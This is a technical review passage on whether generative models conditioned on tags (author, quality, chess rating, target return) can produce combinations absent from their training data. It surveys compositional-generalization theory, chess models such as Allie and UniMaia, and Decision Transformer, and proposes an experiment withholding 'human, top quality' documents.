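This starts from ordinary human writing and favours texts that are more typical of superhuman AI work than of ordinary AI work. Gaudi and colleagues work through a similar case with points on a plane. The three known groups have their centres at (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The condition places the missing group at

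(1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1)

which is correct. Without it, the standard method puts the new points between the second and third groups. The calculation works because each group follows a bell curve whose exact value is known everywhere, including near (1, 1), where there are no data. A language model would have to rely on the tiny, unreliable probabilities described earlier.

Binding errors are mostly not a problem for authorship tags. A document usually has one author tag and one quality tag, and both describe the whole text, so there is no second object for either tag to attach to by mistake. Such errors could occur in a document with several authors, such as a human's article that quotes an AI's proof, if the developers tag each passage separately.

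Results are also harder to check for text. Gaudi and colleagues scored the digits with a classifier trained on every pairing of digit and colour, including those they withheld from the image model. Nobody can train such a classifier to recognize superhuman work by humans, because there are no examples of it.

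## Models trained from scratch with some combinations withheld

Suppose a score measures some feature of a text, such as how densely it is argued. In a training collection, ordinary human documents average 0, ordinary AI documents 1 and superb AI documents 4. There are no superb human documents. If author and quality have separate, additive effects, superb quality adds 3 points to an ordinary document's score, so a superb human document should score 0 + 3 = 3.

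But the effects may not add up. A general formula is

score = a · [AI] + q · [superb] + i · [AI and superb]

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if not. The data give a = 1 and q + i = 3. A superb human document would score q, which is 3 − i. If there is no interaction between author and quality, i is 0 and the answer is 3. If superb documents score higher only because of something AI authors do, i is 3 and the answer is 0. With i = −2 it is 5. All of these fit the three observed cells perfectly. Recombination therefore needs something further, either from the model or from the rest of the data.

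### How simple models fill the missing cell

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies kernel models, which make predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. These models approximate some very wide neural networks. If similarity depends only on how many attribute values two inputs share, the model in effect learns a number for each value and another for each pair of values in the training data. It has no number for an unseen pair, so it always adds up the numbers for the single values, as if i were 0 in the missing cell.

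The model may still not predict 3, because it can store part of the 4 points under the pair "AI, superb", and that part does not carry over to human authors. If single values and pairs count equally, and training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, the prediction for "human, superb" is 1.4. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. They also describe a shortcut bias, in which the model relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in training. Their theory matched the behaviour of several kinds of deep image network on tasks where the effects add together.

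### Conditions on the training data

In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) worked out conditions under which a model must get the missing combinations right. Their model receives the position, shape, size and colour of each of two simple figures as numbers and has to draw the picture, in which one figure can partly cover the other.

Their theorem places two main conditions on the training data. Compositional support means that every version of each figure occurs somewhere in training. Sufficient support means that the pictures vary enough to show each figure completely. This second condition fails if the front figure always hides the same part of the back one, because no picture then shows that part. When both conditions hold, a model that fits the training data perfectly and combines the figures by the true rule will also draw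 every new combination correctly.

The table shows how well the models drew pictures from the full range of combinations. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model did no better than always drawing the average picture.

| Model | Training pictures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole picture | One figure varies, the other keeps to a base form | −0.50 |
| A network for each figure, with a built-in rule for overlaying them | The same | 0.95 |
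| The same | Some positions of a figure never occur | 0.90 |
| The same | The figures are always alike and overlap heavily | 0.59 |

The single network had fitted its training pictures almost as well as the divided one (0.95 against 0.96), so it failed only on new combinations. In the third row, the errors appeared exactly at the missing positions. The conditions are stricter than necessary, because a variant that could never satisfy sufficient support still reached 0.98.

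The authorship table has compositional support, since "human" and "superb" both occur in it, but the rule for combining them is unknown. Wiedemer and colleagues built the overlay rule into their model, and they name language as a case where the model has to learn an unknown rule. In the example with scores, building in the rule would mean fixing i at 0 before training.

A third condition, connected support, comes from *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023). Each task was built by adding together a few hidden modules, each of which is a set of network weights. A student network was trained on inputs and correct outputs for each task and had to infer the modules from them. If there are six modules and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6, every module appears in training, but the student can still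 fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. It may have learned modules 1 to 3 and modules 4 to 6 in forms that work within each group but not together. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 connects the two groups and removes the problem. When connected support and the paper's other conditions hold, the number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

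A collection with only ordinary human documents and superb AI documents is disconnected in this sense, because the two kinds share neither author nor quality. Ordinary AI documents share one of these with each kind and so connect them, which is another reason not to filter them out.

Students that built their weights from modules generalized to new combinations, while two standard designs without modules failed to, whatever the training data. Far too much capacity also hurt generalization in the basic setting. A student with more modules than training tasks can use a separate module for each task and never learn what the tasks have in common.

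### Whether scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks without built-in modules recombine better as they get larger, although the previous result suggests that larger networks might recombine worse. Their networks received a description of each task, much as a language model receives tags. Each task combined up to three of 16 modules. The networks reached an R² of 1.00 on withheld tasks when the description was a list of numbers or a sentence. Less direct descriptions, including one that consisted only of worked examples, gave 0.95 to 0.98 but needed larger networks.

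A possible reason is that memorizing every combination takes capacity that grows exponentially with the number of modules, while combining modules takes a number of neurons that grows only linearly. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can combine modules with that few neurons, but not that training will find such a network.

Scale did not make up for poor coverage. Results fell when a module was missing from the training tasks, when the modules formed disconnected groups, or when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common. A tag for superhuman quality would probably be one of the rare values, even with AI documents included.

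In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) also found that the variety of combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. They trained image classifiers on two attributes with three values each, and each value appeared in only one combination. With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. When the training images covered more than three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on new ones passed 90% on most data sets.

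Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value are enough if the network represents a picture as a sum of parts, one for each attribute. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, this kind of structure is also necessary. In the authorship table, "superb" occurs in only one combination. Developers could create more combinations by tagging several AI systems as separate authors, but whatever those systems have in common would still be tied to superb quality.

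The image generators of Sethi and colleagues also did better when each value appeared in more combinations. When each shape appeared with two colours on average, accuracy on new pairs was near 40%. With four colours it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. The total number of images stayed about the same. A network roughly 14 times as large was better at drawing positions and numbers of objects outside the training range, but no better with sizes or angles.

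Asking for an out-of-range value of one attribute could also reduce accuracy on another attribute whose value was within range. When the requested position was outside the training range, accuracy on size fell from nearly 100% to 9%, even though the sizes were within range. Colour was unaffected. An out-of-range quality tag might likewise weaken the author tag or leave it unaffected, and it isn't possible to predict which from the individual tags.

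With three or more attributes, it matters which pairs of values appear together in training. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), seeing every instruction value at least once was not enough for robots to succeed at new three-part tasks, but seeing the pairs of values could be enough. Adding years or topics to the tags therefore can't make up for the missing pair "human, superhuman", because every request that contains it still includes a pair never seen in training.

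### Combinations that only look new

A further difficulty with language-like data is that two different combinations can be equivalent. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models to apply a sequence of operations to six letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels. They then tested the models on sequences of operations that had not occurred in training, some of which had nearly the same effect as a training sequence. Models trained only on final answers scored 70% when every test sequence had such an equivalent in training, and 4% when none did. They scored zero when the operations were random letter substitutions, where no two sequences were equivalent.

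Models that also learned the intermediate results were nearly perfect on new sequences of a familiar length, including those made of random substitutions. Both kinds of model got worse as operations appeared in positions or pairs that differed from those in training. A test of authorship tags would also have to exclude equivalents of the withheld combination. If excellent human essays remained in the training data under a label such as "prize winner", a good result for "human, top quality" would not prove that the model had recombined the tags.

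A test could also come too early in training, as with Okawa and colleagues' shapes. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracked the language model OLMo-2-7B as it learned to produce word forms whose combination of features was missing from the prompt. Early versions of the model used the closest familiar ending. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested value began to influence the output more than the familiar ending did, but the model produced the exact missing form only at about 3.6 trillion. The combination was missing from the prompt but may have appeared in the training data, so this is only indirect evidence about withheld tags.

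### An experiment on authorship tags

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a language model is pretrained without some combination of author, quality or date and then asked for it. Fan and colleagues came close with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on quality and domain tags, but they were studying training efficiency. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars instead of real documents. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) did withhold properties, such as writing in German or in 70 to 90 words, when training a token that joins two requests. But its Qwen model had already had ordinary pretraining, which probably included short German texts.

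An experiment could withhold the combination of the human tag and a quality level that humans do reach, so that real documents exist to compare with the output. Human documents from 2015 to 2019 are suitable because fluent AI text was still rare, so the human tag is almost certainly right. For each one, a current AI model would write a document of similar length from the same facts, and both would get the same year tag. A grader that does not know who wrote each document would sort them all into five quality levels. Human raters would check a sample, since an automatic grader may prefer an AI's style.

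Two author types, five levels and five years make 50 cells. The researchers remove the five cells for top-quality human work, including near-copies under other tags, and keep those documents for testing. With a million documents of about 1,000 tokens in each of the other 45 cells, the model trains on 45 billion tokens. The main variations are these:

| What changes | Settings |
|---|---|
| Share of top-quality AI documents tagged "human" | 0, 0.001%, 0.1%, 1% |
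| Crossed attributes | Author and quality; then also year; then also topic |
| Model size | 150 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters |

The total amount of text stays the same in every setting. Each setting needs several runs with different seeds because Sethi and colleagues' otherwise identical models differed so much. Another version withholds top-quality human work from 2019 only. If the tag works in that version but fails when top-quality human work is missing from every year, the missing pair is the likely cause.

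The experiment also needs three comparison models. The first trains on all 50 cells and shows the best result to expect. The second trains without tags and shows typical output, which should be human about 44% of the time and top quality about 11% of the time. The third trains without any AI documents below the top quality level, to test whether removing them weakens the author tag.

The researchers then request "human, top quality" and classify each text by author and by quality. The author classifier can train on all 50 cells, because the withheld documents exist. Averages would not be enough, since a mixture of superb AI texts and mediocre human ones could have the same averages as a quite different set. If the model trained on every cell produces the requested kind of text 80% of the time, reasonable thresholds would be:

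| Outcome | Result for "human, top quality" |
|---|---|
| The tag holds | At least 72% of the texts are human in style and of top quality |
| The author tag is overridden | More than half are of top quality but in an AI's style |
| The model reverts to typical output | More than half are human in style but below top quality, or the mixture matches the untagged model's |

Anything else counts as a mixed result. The exact thresholds are a matter of choice, but the researchers should fix them before training.

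A second measurement needs no classifier. For each withheld human document x, the researchers compute

log p(x | human, top) − log p(x | AI, top)

The average difference is clearly positive if the author tag helps the model predict real human work of top quality, and near zero if the tag has no effect at that level. The same difference at the next quality level down shows how strong the tag's effect normally is.

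Testing models on withheld combinations is informative only if they follow their tags on the combinations they trained on. *ConTSG-Bench* (2026), a test of models that generate time series, found that some models lost little accuracy on new combinations only because they responded weakly to the requested attributes even on familiar ones. A model that ignores its author tag everywhere would also lose little accuracy on new combinations.

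If a model given the author tag "human" still writes text that sounds like an AI's, a linear classifier can check whether the model's internal activations encode "human". If they do, the model represents the tag, but the tag doesn't control the writing. Redhardt and colleagues found that image generators composed scenes more successfully when such a classifier could read the requested elements from their activations.

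The runs with tag errors help to separate two causes of an override. At an error rate of 0.001%, the withheld cells contain about 50 documents in total, all written by AIs. If the model writes in a human style when trained on clean tags but shifts to an AI style as these errors increase, it has learned the wrong meaning of the combination from the mislabelled documents. If it writes in an AI style even when trained on clean tags, the link between AI authors and top quality is enough to override the authorship tag, and correcting labels will not help.

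## Chess models told a player's rating

Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its games with both players' ratings, which serve as quality tags. Researchers have trained models to predict human moves from the game so far and those ratings. A user can then combine human authorship with superhuman quality by requesting the moves of a human rated 3500, a level no human has reached.

### Ratings as a measure of quality

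The Elo rating, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, reflects how well a player does against others. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, the usual formula for player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A player can expect to score 50% against an equally rated opponent and 76% against one rated 200 points lower. A player rated 3500 would expect to score about 95% against one rated 3000.

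Quality is much easier to measure in chess than in text, because game results show a model's strength without a rater or grader. Human games are also plentiful. Siu and Istead (2026) collected about 5.2 billion of them from Lichess for *UniMaia*. Only chess engines, which are programs built to win, play at a superhuman level. Very strong moves therefore suggest that a machine played them, as with the unsigned game from 2022.

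A rating of 3500 means different things on different scales, because ratings depend on who plays whom. Siu and Istead put the highest Lichess ratings in early 2026 at about 3400, and they add 500 points to tournament ratings to make the two scales roughly comparable. A request for 3500 is just above the human range on Lichess but far above it on the tournament scale, where the best players are rated around 2800.

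### The token for a rating of 3500

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model, Allie, on 91 million fast games that people played on Lichess in 2022. Allie treats each move as a token and predicts the next one, as a language model does with words. The researchers followed CTRL in putting both players' ratings at the start of every game.

A separate token for each rating would have left few games per token, and nothing would have shown the model that 1500 is close to 1505. The researchers therefore had Allie learn only two vectors, a weak token for a rating of 500 and a strong token for 3000. For any rating k, they mix the two:

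token(k) = γ · weak + (1 − γ) · strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 1750 is an equal mixture. For 3500, γ is −500/2500, or −0.2, which gives

token(3500) = 1.2 · strong − 0.2 · weak

This token lies on the line from weak to strong, past the strong end by a fifth of the distance between the two ends. The formula defines it, but no training game included it, so training does not constrain the moves that follow it. Evenly spaced tokens may not produce evenly spaced playing strength, because the token passes through many layers, which can make the relation nonlinear. The play could get stronger, stay at the level of 3000 or become much weaker.

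Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate current predictor of human moves, uses the same kind of mixture with different endpoints. According to *Chessformer* (2026), its weak vector stands for a rating of 0 and its strong vector for an "engine-level" 5000. Changing the rating means moving along a single straight line, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out. A rating of 3500 is 0.3 · weak + 0.7 · strong. Although this lies between the endpoints, there are no human games at 3500, because *Chessformer* also puts the strongest humans near 3000.

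*Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how the earlier Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, the highest of which is "at least 2000". An out-of-range rating therefore never reaches the network, and a request for 3500 gives exactly the same play as a request for 2000.

### How closely strength follows the rating

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues measured Allie's strength in games against people on Lichess. They usually set Allie's rating tag to the opponent's rating, so a model that followed its tag perfectly would score 50% against everyone. The table shows how strongly four versions of Allie played against opponents rated 2500.

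| How Allie chooses a move | Strength shown |
|---|---|
| Samples from its predicted probabilities | 2136 |
| Always plays the likeliest move, with the rating set to 2500 | 2260 |
| Searches ahead by the same amount for every move | 2318 |
| Searches further where a human would think longer | 2528 |

The rating tag worked well without search at the lower end. Against players rated 1100, the version that samples its moves performed at 1134. At the upper end, it fell 364 points short of the requested rating and scored 11% against players rated above 2400. The researchers report that it lost pieces in ways that strong players don't. Strong play requires calculating ahead, and adding a tag doesn't enable the network to do calculations it otherwise can't.

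The search supplies it from outside. It tries out possible continuations, about 50 per move on average, using Allie's predictions of human moves to choose them and its predictions of the winner to judge them. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues describe this as finding the move probabilities π that maximize

Σ Q(a) · π(a) − λ · D(π, p)

where Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, p holds the predicted human probabilities, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π is from p. The solution is

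π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

The formula multiplies each human probability by a bonus for good moves. It resembles the recombination formula, except that information about quality comes from looking ahead on the board instead of from a tag. A large λ keeps the play close to a human's, while a small λ favours the best move, even if a human would be unlikely to choose it.

Search made Allie stronger without making its play less human, up to grandmaster level. Allie's top move matched the human's 55.9% of the time with search and 55.7% without it, and at ratings of 2300 and above the version with search predicted human moves better. At a rating of 3500, there would be no human moves to compare with. To use the same method for text, a developer would need a reliable measure of text quality in place of Q.

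### UniMaia below and above its training range

Siu and Istead's UniMaia takes the rating in plain English, as part of a description of the game. It builds on a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Siu and Istead froze this network and used about 67 million positions from human games to train an added branch that adjusts the network's computation according to the description. In a test with varied descriptions, UniMaia chose the human's move 56% of the time, compared with 39% for the engine network alone.

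Siu and Istead then kept the position fixed and varied the requested rating from 0 to 3400. The move probabilities mostly changed smoothly, but at ratings far below 600, UniMaia partly reverted to stronger moves. The training data included no ratings below 600 because Lichess didn't allow them at the time. Siu and Istead suggest that the frozen engine network probably has more influence on the moves where the added branch has had little training.

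The highest rating they tried was about the highest in the training data, so the experiment does not show what happens at 3500. If UniMaia also reverted to its engine network there, it would play stronger moves, but they would be a machine's moves, and a developer who measured only strength would think the tag had worked. There is slight evidence that UniMaia's internal computation already becomes more like the engine network's as ratings rise. Across 256 examples, the correlation between the players' ratings and the similarity of the two networks' activations was 0.40.

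The evidence on mismatched opponents is thin. When Siu and Istead varied the rating, they gave both players the same one. For unequal ratings, they report only how often UniMaia predicted the human's move, which generally rose with both players' ratings. This suggests that strong players are more predictable, but it doesn't show that UniMaia would still play at a 2800 level when told that its opponent is rated 1000. Lichess mostly pairs players of similar strength, so such games are rare and one rating largely predicts the other. The opponent's rating could affect how well a model plays, just as the input language affected the output language in the translation models.

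The wording of a request also mattered. In a position where the Alapin Sicilian, a standard opening, was possible, "Play the Alapin Sicilian" made its defining move the most likely one, but "Open with the Alapin Sicilian" made a different move more likely. About a third of the training instruction templates began with "Play", and none began with "Open". Unfamiliar wording can weaken the effect of even a familiar request, so a test of a new rating should keep the wording used in training.

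### ChessGPT and a rating with little effect

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, trained a language model of about 3 billion parameters on chess books, blogs and forums as well as games. Their collection is closer to the authorship table than Allie's, because it includes games by machines:

| Players | Games | Usual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess users | 17.5 million | 1000 to 2000 |
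| 245 professionals | 440,000 | 2000 to 2800 |
| Chess engines | 3 million | 2800 to 3700 |

The games came with headers that could give the players' names and ratings. A rating of 3500 is within range in this collection, but only engines have ratings that high, so a human name with that rating is an unseen combination. For Allie, by contrast, the rating itself is out of range. A predictor that made full use of the headers should continue a game with a human name and a 3500 rating as an engine would.

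ChessGPT made little use of the player ratings it was given. Feng and colleagues requested moves at four rating levels and scored each move by how often it led to a win in real games. Random moves scored about 50.

| Requested rating | Score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 |

Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so these differences could be due to chance. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned an average way of playing because its training did not emphasize the rating enough.

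The model's weakness may be another reason. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, found that ChessGPT chose the right move in 28% of puzzle positions with a forced checkmate in one to three moves. A model with less than a hundredth of the parameters, trained mostly on puzzle positions and their best moves, chose it in 85%. A model that rarely finds strong moves cannot play much better when given a master's rating than when given a beginner's, even if it interprets the rating correctly. Allie has the same problem at 2500, to a lesser degree.

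### Skill inferred from the moves

A model can adjust its level of play without being given a rating. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to continue the written records of 16 million Lichess games, character by character, with the ratings left out. Using the larger model's activations, a linear classifier distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network of the same design. The model had learned to estimate skill from the moves, which helps it predict later moves because weak players tend to keep making weak ones.

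Karvonen then changed the estimate directly by adding a "skill vector" to the model's activations, or subtracting it from them, during play. The vector is the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak players. The opponent was the engine Stockfish at its lowest level, rated roughly 1300. The table gives the larger model's score, with a draw counting as half a win.

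| Start of the game | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The random moves made the model play far below its ability. The classifier labelled 99.4% of games that began with random moves as weak play, so the model was probably continuing them as weak players would. Adding the skill vector restored much of the lost strength, but in games with a normal start it added less than 3 points. Karvonen argues that there was little room for improvement because the players in the training data, whose ratings averaged 1690, were already better than the model.

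The vector can therefore bring out ability that the model has but isn't using, but when Karvonen added too much of it, the model produced illegal moves and random characters. Allie's token for a rating of 3500 also takes a step from weak to strong beyond anything in training. This step enters the network at a different point and may be small enough to do no harm, but Karvonen's result shows that pushing a model further in the "stronger" direction does not always improve its play.

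The results also suggest how a game's moves could override its rating tag. Suppose the header gives a rating of 3500 but the first moves are blunders. The rating should determine the level of play, but the blunders are strong evidence of a weak player. Karvonen's models were not given ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rating or the moves would have more influence. A user who wants strong play would still do better not to start from a badly played game.

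### Playing better than the training players

Even without a rating tag, models can also outplay everyone in their training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on Lichess games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The training data included only the moves and results, and the researchers estimated the models' strength from games against Stockfish.

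The important setting was the temperature τ, which controls how randomly the model chooses moves. The usual method raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. When τ is close to zero, it almost always plays the most likely move. At τ = 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The third model did not surpass the players it was trained on.

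Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose that 40% of players would find the best move in some position, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six different mistakes. At τ = 1, the model finds the best move 40% of the time, like the average player. At τ = 0.5, it finds it

0.4² / (0.4² + 6 · 0.1²) ≈ 73%

of the time, and near zero it finds it practically always. If half of the players fell into the same trap instead, a low temperature would make the model fall into it every time. Voting removes the mistakes that players make individually, but it reinforces the ones they share.

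The researchers also prove, for an idealized case in which every player contributes equally to every position, that a model at τ = 1 performs at the average of its training players and so cannot beat the best of them. In the experiments, lowering the temperature helped mainly in a few positions. It raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some. The games of players rated up to 1500 were also less varied than those of the weaker groups, which may be why the third model gained nothing from the vote.

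In a modest sense, this achieves "human, but better than the training humans". Many people would choose each individual move, but none of them would play the whole game as well. The method is unlikely to reach a rating of 3500, though. Near the top of the human range, the version of Allie that always plays the most likely move gained only 124 points over the version that samples its moves, and it still fell short of its 2500-rated opponents. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues warn that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

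### What "human, rated 3500" elicits

The published tests of Allie, UniMaia and ChessGPT all stop at a requested rating of 3400 or lower, so we can only predict how a model would play if told a higher one. The prediction depends mostly on where the model could get superhuman moves from.

A model like Allie, trained only on human games and used without search, has no source of 3500-level play. It would most likely play in a human style but well below 3500, and quite possibly below 2500, so its moves would match the author tag but not the quality tag. UniMaia has an engine inside it, and ChessGPT's training data contained millions of engine games. If a stronger model of either kind responded to the request at all, it would probably produce an engine's moves, which would match the requested quality but lose the human style. Search can add strength while staying close to human moves, but the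 added strength then comes from the search, and λ rather than the tag determines how much of the human style remains.

An ideal predictor might also take an impossible rating as a sign that the player is secretly using an engine. Some people do this in online games, and an account with such a rating is more likely to belong to one of them than to a new kind of human. In a collection that is supposed to be entirely human, the games of undetected cheats are tag errors, and these errors are probably most common among the strongest moves.

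The experiment proposed above for authorship tags would be simpler in chess. Researchers could train a model with Allie's rating tokens on games by players rated up to 2000, ask it to play at 2500, and compare its strength and moves with those of real 2500-rated players.

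## Agents asked for higher scores than their data contain

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward, researchers have also trained predictors with a tag that records how well each attempt turned out, unlike a chess rating, which describes a player before the game begins. A user can then request a better result than any in the training data. The task's own scoring rules determine whether the agent achieved it, so nobody has to judge.

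### Labelling past play with its result

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known model of this kind, the Decision Transformer, on recordings of other agents' play. They preceded each step with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the recording. If a recording's three steps earned rewards of 2, 0 and 3, their returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. The model learns to predict each action from the recent states, actions and returns-to-go, much as a language model predicts the next word.

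A request then works as follows:

1. The user sets a target score, such as 5.
2. The model predicts an action from the target and the current state, and the agent takes that action.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the target. After a reward of 2, the target is 3.
4. The model predicts the next action from the new target, and so on until the attempt ends.

Weak play is also useful training data. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) points out that actions leading to a mediocre result are correct examples of how to get one.

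If the training data contain some successes, even rare ones, the method can produce success routinely. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent had to pick up a key in the first of three rooms to get a reward at a door in the third. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. A model trained on 10,000 random attempts succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success. Imitating only the best attempts worked about as well (95.1%), so the tag worked much like a filter on the data. In the Atari game Breakout, where data were scarce, the model scored 267.5, while imitating the best 10% of the data scored 28.5. The model had apparently learned things about the game from the weaker play that it could use when asked for a high score.

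### Requests beyond the best recorded score

When Chen and colleagues varied the target, requested and achieved scores were strongly correlated on every task. The two matched almost perfectly in the Atari game Pong and for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, another Atari game, the model could exceed the best score in its data when given a higher target. But that best score was low. In the main comparison, the model scored 2.5 on Seaquest, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100.

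Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at targets higher than any score in the data. They compared Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives the current state and the target as a single input. On the Walker dataset with the most low-scoring play, RvS's score improved as the target rose to about the best recorded score, then dropped sharply when the target went higher. Decision Transformer's score levelled off instead.

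Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the score levelled off because Decision Transformer was ignoring targets unlike those in its training data, not because it was robust to them. The model receives the target as a separate token, and its attention layers can give that token almost no weight. To test this, they joined the target and the state into one token, so that the model could no longer skip the target. The modified model followed its target closely, and its score fell quickly once the target exceeded the scores in the data.

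Decision Transformer may also make little use of familiar targets. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on data from a four-legged robot gave little attention to the target and overshot every score they requested. Their redesigned network has to use the target at each step. It reduced the average gap between requested and achieved scores by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games.

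HalfCheetah, one of the early successes, was a particularly bad case. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that existing models hardly responded to the target on this task. With the same kind of training data Chen and colleagues used, Decision Transformer's typical error was 30.9 points on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. Its usual score on these data is about 37. If the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that scored 37 every time would have an error of about 32, so the target had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues' near-perfect match may have covered a narrower range of targets.

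One remedy, from Nguyen and colleagues, gives high-scoring attempts more weight in training. For networks such as RvS, which perform badly when given unfamiliar targets, it also raises the score labels on the best recorded attempts above any in the data and trains the model to repeat the actions in those attempts. The method as a whole improved RvS by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8%. The raised labels teach a model to imitate the best recorded attempts when asked for a score above any in the data, which is safer than letting performance collapse but doesn't give the user the requested score.

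Much of the work from 2025 avoids requesting impossible scores. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) notes that a good target is both high and present in the data, and that a target fixed in advance can't guarantee both. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), higher targets generally improved performance within a reasonable range, but extreme ones could hurt it. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) examines an agent that plays many Atari games and picks its own targets, some of which never occurred in the data. Choosing feasible targets instead raised its typical score across games from 1.35 to 1.73.

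Another approach supplements the tag with an estimate of each action's long-term score. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, deleted the best attempts from the data for Walker and a hopping robot, then requested scores near and above the best that remained. Decision Transformer often strayed from the target. Their own model proposes many actions at each step and takes the one whose estimated score is closest to the target. If the target is higher than all the estimates, the model takes the action with the highest estimate. Yang and Zhang use a similar estimate during training, penalizing the model whenever a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated score. Their error on HalfCheetah fell from 30.9 to 17.8, and from 19.8 to 1.2 when the data included expert play. In both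 methods, the estimate plays the role that search did in chess, identifying better actions where the tag alone does not.

### High scores that come from luck

Even a target that does occur in the data can mislead a model. Suppose an agent has one choice. A safe action always pays 1. A gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise loses 5, so its average is

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5

Let the training data contain 99% safe choices and 1% gambles. By Bayes' rule, the share of gambles among the attempts that scored 10 is

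(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0) = 100%

A model that has learned the data perfectly will therefore gamble every time the user requests 10, and will lose 5 in nine out of ten cases. More data would only make it more certain. If the user requests 1, it takes the safe action every time and earns more on average.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe this flaw and show that a modest target doesn't always avoid it. In their example, a safe action always pays 1, while one of two gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The data contain all three actions equally often. A third of the attempts that scored 1 used this gamble, so a model asked for a score of 1 takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17.

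The model has learned which actions accompany a score, but the score partly reflects events that the agent did not control, so choosing the same action again may not earn the same score. Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that an attempt reached the target reveals nothing about how the environment's random events turned out.

Their remedy is to change the labels. A network sorts the attempts into groups, and it is trained to make the groups reveal how the agent behaved without helping to predict random events. Each attempt's new label is its group's average score. In the example with 10 and −5, the ideal labels would be 1 for every safe choice and −3.5 for every gamble, including the lucky ones. On three games of chance where the best possible average was 1, the new labels raised the average from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from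 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

The problem had gone unnoticed because many standard tests have little or no randomness. The good results in Pong and with the simulated robots are therefore weak evidence about tasks where luck matters.

### Conditions for trusting a score target

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, state when an ideal model will come close to its target. They assume unlimited data, H steps per attempt and rewards between 0 and 1. Three conditions have to hold:

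- **Coverage.** At least a share α of the attempts in the data reached the target score.
- **Near-determinism.** At each step, the environment departs from its usual response to an action with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The target goes down by exactly the reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer.

The average score then falls short of the target by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

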